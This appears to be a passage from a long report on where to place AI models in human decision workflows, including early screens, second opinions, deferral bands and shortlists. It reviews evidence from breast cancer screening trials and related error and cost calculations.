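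### How an early screen changes the person's threshold

A model can influence people's judgments even when they never see its output. If it screens cases early, a larger share of the cases people read are true cases, and people tend to flag more readily when they see true cases more often. This is known as the *prevalence effect*.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compared two sets of readings of the same 758 Swedish mammograms. Half were from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and half from healthy women. The original radiologists had read them during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The study's radiologists read them as one list, without knowing that half were cancer cases. Both groups used two readers and a consensus discussion.

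| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Without AI, the study's readers recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women, while the original readers had recalled six. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was in the list and lowered their threshold without meaning to. Other differences could explain part of the gap. The study used different radiologists, who had no earlier images or patient histories, and no woman would be called back for tests because of their decisions.

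The AI tool then moved the readers' decisions part of the way back towards those of ordinary screening, because its cut-off had been set to match the specificity of an average radiologist there. The interpolation formula gives a rough check on how selectively they followed it. Before the consensus discussion, the readers flagged 84% of the cancers without AI and 78% with it, while the AI alone flagged 69%, so they moved about 40% of the way to the AI's sensitivity. Their specificity rose from 67% to 85%, about 62% of the way to the AI's 96%. The two percentages would match if the readers had followed the AI at one fixed rate. They did somewhat better than that, because they accepted the tool's result more readily when it cleared healthy women than when it cleared women with cancer. After consensus, they still missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had detected without it, and detected 16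 that they had missed without it.

A real early screen changes prevalence much less than this experiment did. In the German programme, removing every scan tagged normal would have raised prevalence from 6 to 14 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 500 in the experiment. In the running example, prevalence rises from 1% to 2.3%. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect, but it can't be used to estimate the size for a typical screen.

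Some change in threshold is also sensible. Suppose a doctor thinks a case is worth flagging once the chance of disease reaches 5%. At a prevalence of 1%, the scan has to raise the odds of disease about fivefold to reach that level. At 2.3%, it only has to raise them about twofold, provided the doctor's evidence is independent of the model's. A doctor who still required a fivefold increase would turn away some people whose chance of disease is above 5%.

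If the person reading the 4,055 screened cases flagged cases more readily, and their sensitivity rose to 90% while their specificity fell to 90%, they would find about 86 true cases instead of 81, which would make up for the five the screen removed. They would also raise 396 false alarms instead of 198, still fewer than the 495 they would raise by reading every case alone.

The effect should be reversed when someone audits the removed cases as a separate pile, because true cases are so rare there. This is another reason to mix the sampled cases into the ordinary reading list.

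## Choosing between screening first, advising later and dividing the cases

To choose where to place a model, a service has to consider both how errors combine across stages and how people treat advice. Dai and Singh (2024) do this in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* for a patient who may see a specialist, an AI system or both. In their terms, an AI used as a *gatekeeper* examines every patient first and refers only its positives to the specialist. An AI used as a *second opinion* answers after the specialist's provisional diagnosis, and the specialist then makes the final decision.

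### The anchor-and-adjust rule

In Dai and Singh's theory, the first opinion acts as an anchor. If the later opinion agrees, the diagnosis stands. If the two disagree, the specialist weighs them by strength. The later opinion's strength is the prevalence of the condition it names (disease or health), multiplied by the chance that the earlier source misjudges patients with that condition. The anchor's strength is the same product with the roles swapped. The specialist always accepts the later opinion if it is stronger. If it is weaker, the chance of acceptance is its strength divided by the anchor's.

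Write *p* for prevalence, Se1 and Sp1 for the AI's sensitivity and specificity, and Se2 and Sp2 for the specialist's. Three acceptance probabilities then matter:

*a* = min{1, (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp1) / [*p*(1 − Se2)]}, the chance that the specialist's negative overrides a gatekeeper's flag

*b* = min{1, (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp2) / [*p*(1 − Se1)]}, the chance that the specialist withdraws a positive after the AI's negative

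*c* = min{1, *p*(1 − Se2) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − Sp1)]}, the chance that the specialist reverses a negative after the AI's flag.

The missed diagnoses, as a share of all patients, are:

Specialist alone: *p*(1 − Se2)

Gatekeeper: *p*(1 − Se1) + *p* × Se1 × (1 − Se2) × *a*

The formula for a second opinion is *p*(1 − Se1)(1 − Se2) + *p* × Se2 × (1 − Se1) × *b* + *p* × Se1 × (1 − Se2) × (1 − *c*).

The table gives results, as shares of all patients, for an example in which the AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and the specialist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The last row shows the AI deciding alone, an option Dai and Singh leave out.

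| | Missed, 10% prevalence | False alarms, 10% prevalence | Missed, 50% prevalence | False alarms, 50% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist alone | 2.0% | 9.0% | 10% | 5.0% |
| AI as gatekeeper | 2.8% | 0.9% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| AI as second opinion | 2.4% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| AI alone | 1.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A second opinion from an AI can increase misses even when the AI is more sensitive than the specialist. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, a specialist working alone finds 80 of the 100 with the disease and misses 20. The AI wrongly clears eight of the 80, and the specialist accepts all eight clearances because the disease is rare. The AI also flags 18 of the 20 missed patients, but the specialist accepts only 22% of those flags, which rescues four. Misses therefore rise from 20 to 24 (20 + 8 − 4).

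At 50% prevalence the specialist accepts every correction in either direction. The AI catches 90 of the 100 patients the specialist had missed and wrongly clears 40 the specialist had caught, so misses fall to 50. But accepting every correction means reporting the AI's answer every time, so the last two rows match.

Dai and Singh's abstract states that using AI as a second opinion reduces missed diagnoses. Their own Proposition 3 contradicts this at low prevalence. It proves that there is a threshold below which a second opinion increases misses. For accuracies like those in the example, the threshold is

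Se2(1 − Se1)(1 − Sp1) / [Se1(1 − Se2)² + Se2(1 − Se1)(1 − Sp1)],

or 18.2%. (The formula takes other forms for other combinations.) Most screening programmes work far below that. A gatekeeper reduces misses only if the AI is more sensitive than the specialist and prevalence exceeds

(1 − Sp1) / [(1 − Sp1) + (1 − Se2/Se1)],

which is 47.4% here. What does hold at every prevalence is that a second opinion misses no more than a gatekeeper does, and that a gatekeeper causes no more unnecessary treatment than a second opinion does.

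The harm at 10% prevalence comes from showing the AI's negatives to a specialist who has already found the disease. Using the AI only to check the specialist's negatives, as a safety net, avoids this harm. Under the same rule, the safety net would miss 1.6% of patients and raise false alarms in 10.8%.

### Adding the costs of errors

Dai and Singh then assign a loss to each kind of error. They recommend the gatekeeper for low-risk patients and the second opinion for high-risk ones. If a miss is much worse than an unnecessary treatment, using no AI can be best for a range of risk in between. In their example, a miss counts three times as much as an unnecessary treatment, the AI has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 62%, and the specialist has a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 95%. Using no AI is then best only between 31% and 35% prevalence, where the formulas imply that it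 reduces the expected loss by at most about 1.5%.

Including the option of letting the AI decide alone changes the ranking in the table's example. At 10% prevalence, the gatekeeper is the best of the four if a miss is less than 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the AI alone is best if a miss is more harmful than that. The second opinion is never better than both. These comparisons leave out the specialist's time, because Dai and Singh treat consultations as free. The gatekeeper in the example would refer only 180 of 1,000 patients, so a service short of specialists would have another reason to choose it.

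Dai and Singh also suggest choosing a pathway for each patient. Using records of 210 people, 47 of them with glaucoma, they predicted each person's risk from age, gender and simple eye measurements, then assigned the pathway with the lowest expected cost. When they assumed that a miss costs three times as much as overtreatment and that specialists detect only 60% of cases, using a highly sensitive AI as a second opinion for everyone cut the calculated cost by 38% to 68% compared with no AI. When the two errors cost the same, the gatekeeper did better. The savings follow from the assumed accuracies and the anchoring rule, and the simulation involved no decisions by real doctors.

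### Two assumptions that matter

The theory assumes that the AI and the specialist err independently. At 10% prevalence, if all ten of the AI's misses per 1,000 patients are among the specialist's 20, the gatekeeper misses 20 instead of 28, and the second opinion about 18 instead of 24. If both wrongly flag the same 90 healthy patients, the gatekeeper produces 90 false alarms instead of nine and loses its main advantage. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit health systems can use to check for shared errors.

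The workflow itself can also undermine independence. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the AI's recommended next steps completely matched the clinician's in 52% of cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first.

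The anchoring rule is harder to defend. It requires the specialist to know the prevalence and both error rates, and to apply them consistently. Dai and Singh take it from general research on anchoring and have not fitted it to doctors using AI. The veterinary radiologists described earlier revised only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the model's. If specialists revised 5% of conflicting answers in each direction, a second opinion would reduce misses from 2.0% to 1.95% at 10% prevalence, and from 10% to 9.75% at 50%. Any fixed revision rate reduces misses at every prevalence as long as the AI is more sensitive than the specialist. The 18.2% threshold therefore exists only if doctors accept an all-clear more readily than a flag when disease is rare. That is plausible, and the readers in the eye-tracking study behaved somewhat like this, but a service should measure both rates among its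 own staff before relying on the threshold.

Doraiswamy and Benioff describe how a Duke University team that included one of them tested a tool for spotting swelling and tiny bleeds in the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. The tool helped expert radiologists find subtle spots but also mistook harmless blurs for dangerous ones. Doraiswamy and Benioff advise a careful human reading first, with the tool as a second opinion. This order suits a tool that finds things people miss, provided the people are good at rejecting its false alarms.

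### When a model draws up the shortlist

Theories of yes-or-no decisions don't fit a recruiter choosing one person from a pool, or a doctor choosing one diagnosis from many. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies how an algorithm and a person can together pick the best of *n* options. The algorithm ranks the options and shows the top *k*, and the person picks one of them. With *k* = 1 the algorithm decides alone, and with *k* = *n* the person does.

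Each party ranks the options with some error. In the *Mallows model*, the probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φ × *d*), where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the two parties are equally accurate and rank independently, a shortlist of two always gives them a better chance of picking the best option than either has alone.

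With three options and φ = 1, for example, the algorithm and the person each rank the best option first 66.5% of the time when working alone. The algorithm leaves the best option off a shortlist of two 9% of the time. A person who judges independently corrects the order at least 73% of the time when the algorithm has ranked the best option second, and overturns it at most 27% of the time when the algorithm has ranked the best option first. Together, the algorithm and the person choose the best option 69.3% of the time.

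Anchoring on the displayed order can reverse this gain. Under full anchoring, the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and makes random errors around it. They overturn the algorithm's top choice 27% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Since it is usually right, the joint success rate falls to 55.2%. Donahue and colleagues prove that full anchoring makes the pair perform worse than the algorithm alone for any shortlist of more than one item, however accurate either party is. In simulations with partial anchoring, the pair could still outperform the algorithm if the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

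The gain also depends on whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate. A person with φ = 1.3 and an algorithm with φ = 1 succeed together 74.3% of the time, just above the person's 74.2% alone. If the accuracies are swapped, the pair succeeds only 71.4% of the time, below the algorithm's 74.2% alone. Making the algorithm more accurate helps little when it already shortlists the best option nearly always, whereas no later step can correct the person's errors in the final choice.

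An employer could apply this by showing finalists in random order, without scores, to a recruiter who has not seen the ranking. The recruiter then can't be swayed by the ranks or scores, but the recruiter's judgments can still overlap with the model's when both favor the same features of a résumé. The result also concerns only the single best option, whereas most employers would be happy with any of several good candidates.

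### Separate roles or joint review

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol want radiologists and AI to stop reading the same case together. RSNA quotes Rajpurkar as saying, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." In an editorial quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, he and Topol argue that dividing the work into segments avoids both automation neglect and automation bias. The division can vary within one hospital. For example, a trauma centre might let AI take the first look at chest X-rays overnight, but have doctors go first when teaching trainees.

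The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this proposal. Given the mistakes radiologists made in using the model's output, the best design sent cases either to people or to the AI, and rarely to people assisted by AI. Rajpurkar is a co-author of that study, so it isn't independent support. He also has a commercial interest. According to Orenstein's *Getting Along With AI* (2025), Rajpurkar and his father founded a company in 2024 that builds systems to detect many conditions in one scan. In the same article, Rajpurkar concedes that the evidence on bias comes from narrower tools, and that broader systems might work better alongside people.

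The best argument for joint review is that the model and the doctor have different information. Suppose a model gives a scan a 1% chance of cancer, but the radiologist knows the patient has felt a lump in the area scanned. If a router sends the scan only to the model, nobody combines these facts. Orenstein interviewed two Stanford radiologists, Curtis Langlotz and Nina Kottler, and both favour collaboration. Kottler's practice tested several models on thousands of examinations and found that the models and the doctors each caught disease the other missed. Langlotz thinks that studies in which AI alone beats AI with an expert show a need for better training. The experimental evidence is less clear. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some doctors used an AI agent while reasoning, and others saw its suggestions after making their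 own diagnosis. Those who used it throughout did about as well as the others, and in some cases better.

The two camps' positions are less opposed than their slogans. Langlotz accepts that AI may work best unsupervised on screening scans that are almost certainly normal, which is close to Rajpurkar's case allocation. The argument for separation is stronger when the person and the model both see the same image and little else, while the argument for joint review is stronger when the person has important information the model lacks.

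The two-out-of-three rule from the error calculations uses both judgments without any advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the rule with an adviser and attributes its advantage to people not having to judge the quality of the AI's advice before giving their own opinion. The size of that advantage depends on how well people would have told good advice from bad and how readily they follow advice in general.

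### Setting the band for deferral

Deferral needs a rule for which cases the model keeps. Usually the model decides when its estimated probability is very low or very high, and people decide the rest. The best cutoffs depend on how harmful each kind of error is and how accurate people are on cases at each estimated probability.

Suppose a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms, a human reading costs a tenth of a false alarm, and the person has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% at every score. For a case with probability *x* of being a true one, the expected costs are:

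Model clears it: 20*x*

Model flags it: 1 − *x*

Person reads it: 20*x* × 0.15 + (1 − *x*) × 0.05 + 0.1.

Clearing a case has the lowest expected loss when the chance of disease is below about 0.9%, and flagging it does when the chance is above 21.5%, so people should read the cases in between. A symmetrical rule, such as "automate when the model is 95% sure", would clear some cases with a 4% chance of disease.

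All this assumes the model is *calibrated*, meaning that 2% of the cases it scores at 2% are true. Say the model scores 5,000 cases at 0.5% and clears them. If it is calibrated, they include 25 true cases. If the real share is 2%, they include 100, and people would have found 85 of them. Only an audit of the cleared cases would reveal the error. If the model is underconfident and scores very safe cases at 2%, people read thousands of them needlessly, but the service can see from the results that almost none are true. It can recalibrate the model by grouping old cases by score and replacing each score with the share of true cases in its group. This requires outcomes from the whole range of scores, including those at which the model decides alone.

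Calibrated scores are still not enough to divide the cases reliably. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without further information about how two parties' predictions relate, the only reliable ways to combine them amount to not collaborating. It suggests letting one party handle only "obvious" cases, but a very confident score doesn't make a case obvious. Among 1,000 cases with a calibrated score of 2%, about 20 are true, and a person might be able to recognise every one.

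Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured the missing information in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 members of the public to judge whether statements were true, and showed them GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each one was true. *V*(*x*) is the share of answers that were correct when the displayed probability was *x*. The model alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so it should decide wherever that figure is above *V*(*x*). People did better than the model when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69, but outside that range they would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

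They then tested the resulting designs on new participants:

| Design | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People decide everything, without the model's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| Model decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the estimate | 74.9% |

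Once the model had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest added almost nothing. Dividing the cases also cut the average human time per statement by more than half. This is good evidence for separate roles, but it comes from amateurs checking facts, and both kinds of error were counted equally.

The method's practical advantage is that one curve predicts the results of many designs. Four of the five tested designs that used people came within about one percentage point of the forecasts made from the first experiment. People working without the estimate did 1.6 points better than forecast, probably because the statements the model was confident about were also easier for people. A service that uses deferral should expect the reverse, because its staff will be less accurate on the hard cases they receive than on all cases on average.

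Withholding uncertain predictions also has risks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with a model that hid its less certain predictions. This reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives. Some clinicians may have been reassured by a missing prediction. A service could guard against this by telling staff how common true cases are among the cases it sends them.

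### A procedure for choosing

1. Have people and the model judge the same cases separately, ideally in a silent trial, and count the true cases each missed and both missed.
2. Set the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, and the cost of a reading.
3. Calculate the total cost of each placement at its own best cut-off, with people working alone as the baseline. Use the low end of the interval for the model's sensitivity.
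4. For any design in which people see the output, run a small trial to measure how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong.
5. Drop any placement that would exceed the staff's capacity or whose errors the service couldn't detect. Choose the cheapest of the rest.

The table shows which facts usually decide the result.

| Placement | Facts in its favour | Facts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
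| Early screen | Low prevalence, scarce readers, and a model that removes few cases people would have found | No way to learn the outcomes of removed cases |
| Re-ordered queue | Delay does harm, and staff read every case in the end | Staff never reach the end of the queue |
| Late adviser, shown with the case | Staff reject most wrong advice, and they know things the model doesn't | Staff stop searching when the model flags nothing |
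| Adviser after a provisional answer | Staff revise mainly when the model is right | Staff almost never revise, or withdraw correct findings |
| Safety net | Misses are very costly, and the model catches many of the ones people make | Person and model miss the same cases, or nobody has time for second looks |
| Deferral | Calibrated scores, and a clear difference in who is better at which cases | People's best evidence is invisible to the model |
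| No model | Every placement costs more than the baseline, or the service cannot check the model's errors | People are overloaded, or miss many cases the model would find |

Prevalence affects several rows. In Orenstein's article, Kottler says that AI is more reliable for ruling out a disease when the disease is rare, and that its positive findings are more trustworthy in an emergency department, where acute disease is common.

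### When the model becomes more accurate than the reviewer

If the AI's sensitivity and specificity in the first example rise to 98% and the specialist is unchanged, Dai and Singh's rule has the specialist accept every correction at 10% prevalence. A second opinion then misses disease in 0.2% of patients and wrongly flags 1.8%, the same as the AI alone. The gatekeeper misses disease in 2.0%, ten times as many, and most of these are patients the AI correctly flagged but the specialist rejected.

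Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this shift for people who, like the chest X-ray readers described earlier, treat a model's advice as separate evidence. The advice then has a value, which is whatever the model adds to the person's knowledge, and a penalty, which is the damage from counting shared facts twice. The best arrangement depends on how much of the model's information the person already has:

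- With little overlap, assistance helps even when the model is weak, and full automation becomes best once the model is strong enough.
- With moderate overlap, the service should withhold a weak model, use a better one as an adviser, and automate when it is better still.
- With high overlap, assistance is never best, and the service should go straight from people alone to the model alone.

Automation eventually does best in all three cases, but this assumes that people never get better at using the advice. Experimental evidence is consistent with this result. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which collaboration improved results when people were better than the model and made them worse when the model was better. Epocrates treats radiology as an exception because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there.

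Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how their own design would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 with web access, replaced GPT-4o. They kept the human accuracy curve fixed, so these results are forecasts. The model alone would be right 86.4% of the time. Requiring people to decide every case with its help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Most of those statements lie near the edges of the band, where people are barely better than the model. A service in that position would do better to have its reviewers spend most of their time auditing the model's decisions and handling cases where they have information the model lacks.

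## Evidence from breast cancer screening

In many countries, including Germany, two trained readers examine every screening mammogram, often without seeing each other's opinion. This is called *double reading*. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, which is called *arbitration*. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between two rounds of screening in a woman whose last mammogram the readers had judged normal.

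Interval cancers are the main way to check for missed cases, but not all of them result from reading errors. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 women's scans and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

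Breast screening is a good field for comparing placements because the decision whether to recall a woman stays the same wherever the model is placed. Programmes also keep the images, both readers' opinions and the later diagnoses, so researchers can test a model in several positions on past scans. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) reviews 31 studies with more than two million examinations, although several of the studies still lack complete data on interval cancers.

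Sensitivity figures from different studies are not comparable, so only comparisons within a study are much help in deciding where to place a model. A London study described below followed women for 39 months and counted cancers found at the next screening round as misses. By that measure, the sensitivity of ordinary double reading was 48%. In a Swedish trial with a two-year follow-up, it was 73.8%.

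### Leaving low-risk scans unread

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading scans from the same 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, AI software assessed the scans first. Those it rated low-risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support.

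The second strategy reduced reading by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, an increase of 15.2% (95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%). It also recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%), so it failed the trial's test that recall not rise beyond a set margin.

The early screen can't have caused either increase directly, because a scan that nobody reads leads to no recall and no diagnosis. The increases must come from the scans the radiologists did read. The software's marks may have drawn their attention to small tumours, and the higher share of cancers among those scans may have made them more willing to recall patients (the prevalence effect).

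The results by type of scan support this. With ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast, both stayed stable, and the strategy saved slightly more reading (65.5% against 62.1%). The screen removed a similar share of the work in both groups, so detection and recall probably differed because of how the support changed the readers' decisions.

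*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. That is a net gain of 43 cancers, but the published rates imply about 30, so the company may have counted differently. If the 11 is right, the early screen caused at most 11 misses, because radiologists may have read some of those scans and missed the cancer themselves.

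#### Cancers that both strategies miss

In a *paired* trial like this, each woman's scan goes through both strategies, so differences between women can't explain the result. The trial also gives a reliable ratio of the two sensitivities without follow-up, because both are fractions of the same total number of cancers. Suppose two strategies find 200 and 230 cancers in the same women, with 240 different cancers between them. If both miss another 60, their sensitivities are 67% and 77%, a ratio of 1.15. If both miss another 120, the sensitivities fall to 56% and 64%, but the ratio is still 1.15.

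But a paired trial can't show which of these pairs of figures is correct. When both strategies miss a cancer, the woman has no further tests, so neither count includes the cancer until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it.

Longer follow-up reveals cancers that both strategies missed, but not which strategy would have led to fewer interval cancers. If a recall by either strategy leads to tests, doctors treat the cancers that only one strategy caught, so nobody learns whether those cancers would have surfaced before the next screening round. To compare interval cancers, researchers need separate groups of women, each screened with only one strategy.

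#### How many cancers an early screen removes

In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran the software used in Córdoba on 99,489 Norwegian examinations that two radiologists had already read. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Their counts show how many cancers a programme would miss by leaving low-scoring examinations unread.

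| Scores left unread | Examinations removed | Screen-detected cancers removed (of 688) | Interval cancers with these scores (of 195) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3 | 13 |
| 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 | 44 |
| 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 | 64 |
| 1 to 8 | 79.4% | 42 | 84 |
| 1 to 9 | 89.5% | 71 | 108 |

The number of missed cancers rises steeply if examinations scoring above 7 go unread. Examinations scoring 8 contain as many screen-detected cancers as those scoring 1 to 7 combined. If only examinations scoring 1 to 5 go unread, 15 cancers are missed among 55,150 examinations, so a random audit of 3,000 of them would contain fewer than one missed cancer on average.

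The interval cancers in the last column are not extra losses, because both radiologists had cleared those scans. But they limit what the software could add, since even a reader who followed up every high score would have missed the 44 interval cancers whose scans scored 5 or less.

An early screen also prevents some needless recalls. In the German study, radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose scans the software had tagged normal, and found 45 cancers among them. That is 68 recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven in the whole programme. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled leaving those scans unread, the recall rate was 15.0% below the comparison group's. So in Spain, the support probably raised recall by more than the screen lowered it.

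### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial gives the best evidence for any placement, because it randomised women and then measured interval cancers. The software's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas for them. A radiologist read every scan, so the software never ended a case by itself.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for 105,934 women. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

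| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interim analysis had already found 44% less reading, ecancer reports.

The trial mainly tested whether replacing some double reading would increase interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set 1.20 as the highest acceptable ratio, and the upper end of the interval fell just below it, so the trial passed. The 12% reduction that press coverage emphasised could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that the trial was too small to show superiority on this measure.

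The sensitivity result is statistically clearer but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if no interval cancer is prevented. With 6.4 cancers found and an unchanged interval rate of 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

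With roughly 53,000 women in each group, these rates mean that screening with AI found about 74 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening found them, and finding those early is useful, but others might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

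MASAI changed both how many people read each scan and what the software showed them. No group had the sorting without the marks, so the trial can't separate their effects. Its setting was also favourable. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced readers.

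### "Normal" tags and a safety net in Germany

The German study, which combined "normal" tags with a safety net, was much larger than MASAI but was not randomised. Radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to open the AI viewer. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer, and only one reader had done so for 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group.

These choices weren't neutral. The software rated 59.4% of scans in the AI group as normal, against 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the groups so that they matched on the software's prediction and on which radiologists had read the scans. The correction matters a great deal:

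| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Adjustment more than doubled the relative gain in detection and turned a 16% increase in recalls into a small decrease. Eisemann and colleagues ran a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the adjustment works. The estimated difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but the interval does not rule out a bias of several per cent.

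The safety net's records are easier to interpret. The software rated 3,959 scans in the AI group as highly suspicious. Radiologists using the viewer called 2,233 of these scans unsuspicious and then saw an alert. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Of these recalls, 38% found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group.

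The 204 cancers are an upper limit on what the safety net added, because the other reader might have flagged some of those scans anyway. The adjusted difference of one cancer per 1,000 women would amount to about 260 extra cancers across the AI group, so the safety net can't account for the whole estimated gain. Chance, remaining bias or changes in how radiologists read scans could explain the rest.

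More than half of the adjusted gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and sometimes never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. The published outcomes are detection and recall, so it's not yet clear whether the extra diagnoses reduced interval cancers.

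### In the second reader's place

Replacing the second reader with software halves first-line reading by people, but people must still settle disagreements between the first reader and the software. Most simulations have to rely on guesses about how people would settle these disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers working in pairs instead arbitrated 8,732 real cases from two London centres. The final sample was 45,602 women.

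After arbitration, the AI arm's sensitivity was 49.2%, against 48.0% with two human readers, and its specificity was 96.8%, against 96.5%. Both results met the test for being no worse. But the software had seemed to offer much more than that before arbitration:

| Cancers flagged | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
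| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

The AI arm initially flagged 124 cancers that ordinary screening had missed, but only 31 of them stayed flagged. In total, arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women with cancer whom it had marked for recall. They also correctly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had marked for recall, so telling arbitrators to trust the software more would bring back many false alarms.

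Some of the overruled flags were right only by luck. Experts had marked the tumour for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these the software had marked the wrong place. In 24, it had marked only the tumour. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, which the software did not analyse. Arbitrators may have seen no change since the last scan and concluded that the marked area was harmless.

A companion study shows how far an assumed arbitration can differ from a real one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same software on 115,973 mammograms and simulated replacing the second reader with it. Detection rose by 17.7% in the simulation. In the study with real arbitrators, detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, which could be chance. The samples differ, so not all of the gap is due to arbitration, but a screening service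 that relied on the simulation would probably detect fewer cancers than it expected.

The labour saved also depended on the arbitration rule. At one London centre, which arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142% with the software. At the other, which already arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall, they rose by 22%. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. The software could not process 8.7% of the scans, such as those of women with implants, so these would still need two human readers.

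England's EDITH trial is now testing this placement on a much larger scale. It has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes the trial as running at 30 sites and testing whether software can replace the second reader.

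### An extra read after the people have finished

The Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues measured two placements of the software, separately and together. The software was used live as a safety net, while its role as second reader was simulated on the same scans and limited to women whom both the software and the first reader had cleared.

| Compared with double reading | Human readings | Cancers found | Recalls |
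| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety net alone | +6% | +10.4% | +11.3% |
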